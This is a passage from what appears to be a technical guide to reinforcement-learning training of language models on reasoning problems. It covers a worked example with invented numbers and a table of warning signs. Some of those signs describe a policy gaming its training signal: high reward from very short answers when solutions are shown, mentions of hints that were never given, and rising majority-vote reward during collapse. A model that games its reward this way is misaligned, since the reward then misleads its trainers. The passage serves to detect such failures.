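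These curves show that teaching declined as the policy improved, which the rule guarantees. I-SDPO's lead over training that never withdraws the teacher is better evidence that the decline helps. Withdrawing the teacher on a fixed schedule would test whether the decision has to depend on each problem.

### A worked batch of three problems

The numbers in this example are invented. The policy makes eight attempts at each problem:

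| Problem | Correct | Advantages | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | All 0 | No update |
| B | 3 | +1.29 if correct, −0.77 if wrong | GRPO |
| C | 0, with three responses cut off | All 0 | Investigate |

Problem B doesn't need an expert. It has enough correct and wrong rollouts for TAPO-style repairs, but GRPO alone already provides a signal, so the trainer might save the extra computation for problem C.

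For C, the trainer doubles the response limit and draws 24 new attempts, which all finish but are all wrong. A policy with a 10% success rate would get all 24 wrong only about 8% of the time, so more sampling is unlikely to be worthwhile.

Problem C has a reference solution, so the policy uses it to diagnose one failed attempt and writes four continuations from just before the error. One reaches the right answer. The trainer checks that this continuation neither mentions the reference nor states the answer without deriving it. Without the diagnosis in its context, the policy gives 15% of the continuation's tokens a probability below 0.2, compared with 20% in its usual rollouts, so the text is close to its own writing. The trainer replaces one failure in the group with this solution, which receives an advantage of +2.65, while the other attempts each receive −0.38.

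If all four continuations had failed, the trainer could have revealed part of the reference solution, then asked a stronger model for a plan that the policy could carry out. Copying the stronger model's full solution, with a limit on the weight of unlikely tokens, would have come last. If that had also failed, the trainer would have set the problem aside and tried it again later.

On the next pass, the policy solves C once in eight unaided attempts, so C moves to GRPO without help. Problem A drops to five correct out of eight. If the policy's true success rate were still 95%, a result this low would occur about 0.6% of the time. A is therefore worth retesting, but a few such drops will happen by chance in a set of thousands of problems.

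### When to stop or change the run

The procedure assumes that the policy is still working properly. These signs suggest that it isn't, or that the help is teaching the wrong thing:

| Sign | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Many more responses hit the length limit | Reinforcement learning on a majority vote, in which the share rose from 47% to 96% in one round | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint |
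| Training reward is high, but responses are very short and unaided accuracy is poor | A version of RGPO that always showed the full solution | Hide the solution and test without hints |
| Training tasks improve while held-out tasks get worse | Converted expert attempts in the BEPA experiments | Have the policy rewrite the expert's solutions |
| Responses mention a hint that isn't in the prompt | OPSD, in runs by Yang and colleagues | Remove such text and restrict or withdraw the teacher |
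| Problems the policy used to solve start to fail | STaR, in the experiments by Xu and colleagues | Retest with more attempts, then reduce fine-tuning |

The STaR example shows why average accuracy isn't enough. Xu and colleagues tested 1,163 problems that Qwen3-8B solved about half the time. After training, average accuracy had risen by 5.6 points, but 106 problems had gone from mostly solved to mostly unsolved. Repeated evaluations of the untrained model typically produced eight such changes. A trainer needs this kind of baseline before concluding that training caused the losses.

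The training signal can also look good while the policy fails. In the majority-vote run in the table, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% over the same round, and more of the attempts matched the vote. All three seeds of that setup ended in endless repetition, after one, two or three rounds.

When all-wrong groups become more common, a rule like I-SDPO's sends more groups to the teacher. This is the right response if the trainer has just added harder problems. But if the policy is failing on problems it used to solve, the rule still sends more groups to the teacher, which may be a slowly updated copy of the same failing policy. The trainer should then pause the run and test the last good checkpoint on those problems. If that checkpoint still solves them, the policy has deteriorated, and training should restart from there with a smaller learning rate or less teaching.
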